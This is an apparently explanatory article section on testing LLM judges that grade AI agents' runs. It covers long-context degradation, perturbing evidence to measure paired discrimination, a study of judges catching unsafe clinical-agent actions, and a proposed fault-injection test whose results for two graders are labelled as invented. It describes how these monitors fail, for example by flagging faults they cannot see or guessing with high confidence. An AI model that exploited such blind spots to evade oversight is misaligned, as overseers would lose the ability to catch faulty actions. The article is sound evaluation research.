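There seems to be no published test of known-answer checks on graders. The closest evidence comes from question answering. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question, then tested separately whether models could recite the relevant text and whether they could solve the problem. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems without error, about as many as with short prompts,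 but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower.

The gap was even wider for a simple task, adding three numbers from a list. At around 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score fell 8 points. The effect varies greatly between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in the prompt, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the exam questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

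A correct code therefore shows that the text reached the grader, but not that the grader used it. Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. GPT-4o's results on one benchmark improved by up to 4% when it first recited the relevant passages and then answered from a short prompt containing only those. A grader could follow the same two steps, although it may miss the passage that matters.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

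To test whether a grader weighs a passage, a developer can change the passage and see whether the verdict changes with it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated customer-support agent. A program produced 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The measure is

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

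It is zero for a grader that can't tell the two apart. (The measure of the same name in the clinical-notes study has a chance level of 0.5.)

A 14-billion-parameter grader that received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs for each of four types of fault. None of these faults changed the reply, so the grader had no evidence of them. It flagged the correct originals just as often, and its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Faults that don't appear in the grader's input are a useful control, because paired discrimination other than about zero would indicate a mistake in the test.

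*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) comes closest to a published test that removes a grader's evidence in steps. Six open models judged 416 faulty runs of an agent that works with patients' electronic health records, and the 193 correct runs they were based on. The table averages the results of the six graders, all instructed to examine each step.

| What the grader received | Discrimination when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
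|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The health record's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With less evidence, the graders flagged more runs, including more than half of the correct ones. A developer who knew the usual rate of flags would notice the rise but not know what caused it. Ghafouri also included 60 runs with harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number. Such controls show whether a grader responds to the fault or to anything that looks edited.

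### A fault test for a whole grading pipeline

The same approach can test how a grader and its harness respond to limits. The developer starts with 200 answers whose true labels are known, half of them correct. The passage that decides the verdict should fall in the first, second, third or last quarter of the text equally often. The test then has four parts:

1. Grade every answer whole, with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, and repeat the run to measure normal variation.
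2. Cut the same answers to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length from the end, leaving the rubric and instructions intact.
3. Restore the full text and lower the reasoning budget to 2,000, 500 and 0 tokens, with separate room for the verdict.
4. Restore the budget and block the replies to 20 randomly chosen calls, including their retries, so that they time out.

For each step, the developer plots coverage, accuracy, and confident errors, the last two as shares of all 200 items. A confident error here is a wrong verdict with a stated confidence of at least 90%. The results below are invented. Grader A degrades gracefully, and its harness leaves missing scores empty. Grader B degrades silently, and its harness records a timeout as "incorrect".

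| Condition (invented results) | A: coverage | A: accuracy | A: confident errors | B: coverage | B: accuracy | B: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, 8,000 reasoning tokens | 98% | 90% | 3% | 100% | 91% | 4% |
| 75% of the text | 80% | 71% | 3% | 100% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% of the text | 55% | 48% | 2.5% | 100% | 70% | 22% |
| 25% of the text | 29% | 25% | 2% | 100% | 60% | 31% |
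| 2,000 reasoning tokens | 94% | 86% | 3% | 100% | 87% | 6.5% |
| 500 reasoning tokens | 80% | 71% | 3.5% | 100% | 79% | 12.5% |
| No reasoning tokens | 66% | 56% | 4% | 100% | 73% | 17% |
| 20 calls time out | 88% | 81% | 2.5% | 100% | 87% | 3.5% |

Grader B has the higher accuracy in every row, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. But its lead comes from guessing. At 25% of the text, the deciding passage remains in a quarter of the answers. If B is right on 91% of those and on half of the others, its accuracy is

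0.25 × 91% + 0.75 × 50% ≈ 60%

An ideal grader would give a verdict only when the text still contained the deciding passage, so its coverage would be 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. Grader A's coverage stays close to these values, and its confident errors remain flat. Grader B's coverage doesn't change, while its confident errors rise. With half of the text, B returns 60 wrong verdicts and A returns 14.

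The timeouts test the harness more than the grader. Grader B's accuracy drops by only four points, partly because "incorrect" is the right label for half of the 20 timed-out items. Its coverage stays at 100%, and its confident errors even fall slightly. The status field shows the fault most clearly, because it should list 20 timeouts but lists none.

Using the same items at each step makes real changes easier to distinguish from noise. B's confident errors rise from 8 with the whole text to 24 with 75% of it. If 18 items became confident errors and 2 stopped being so, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,500 tests. Measuring rare errors takes more items. Mohammadi's grader raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of the runs in real use were faulty, almost half of its flags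 could be false.

The test needs about 1,800 calls, including the repeat of the first run. At an average of 6 cents per call, as in the earlier pricing example, it would cost about $108. A developer should repeat the test whenever the grader, provider or software version changes, because default limits can change too.

The test may also have gaps. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) checked a suite of test programs by running 16 deliberately broken solutions through it. The suite caught 15 but missed one that wrongly reordered the calling program's list, because the only relevant check used a list that was already in order. The study kept this miss in its results. A fault test for graders would have a similar gap if every cut fell mid-sentence, because it would miss a grader that overlooks cuts made at the end of a sentence.
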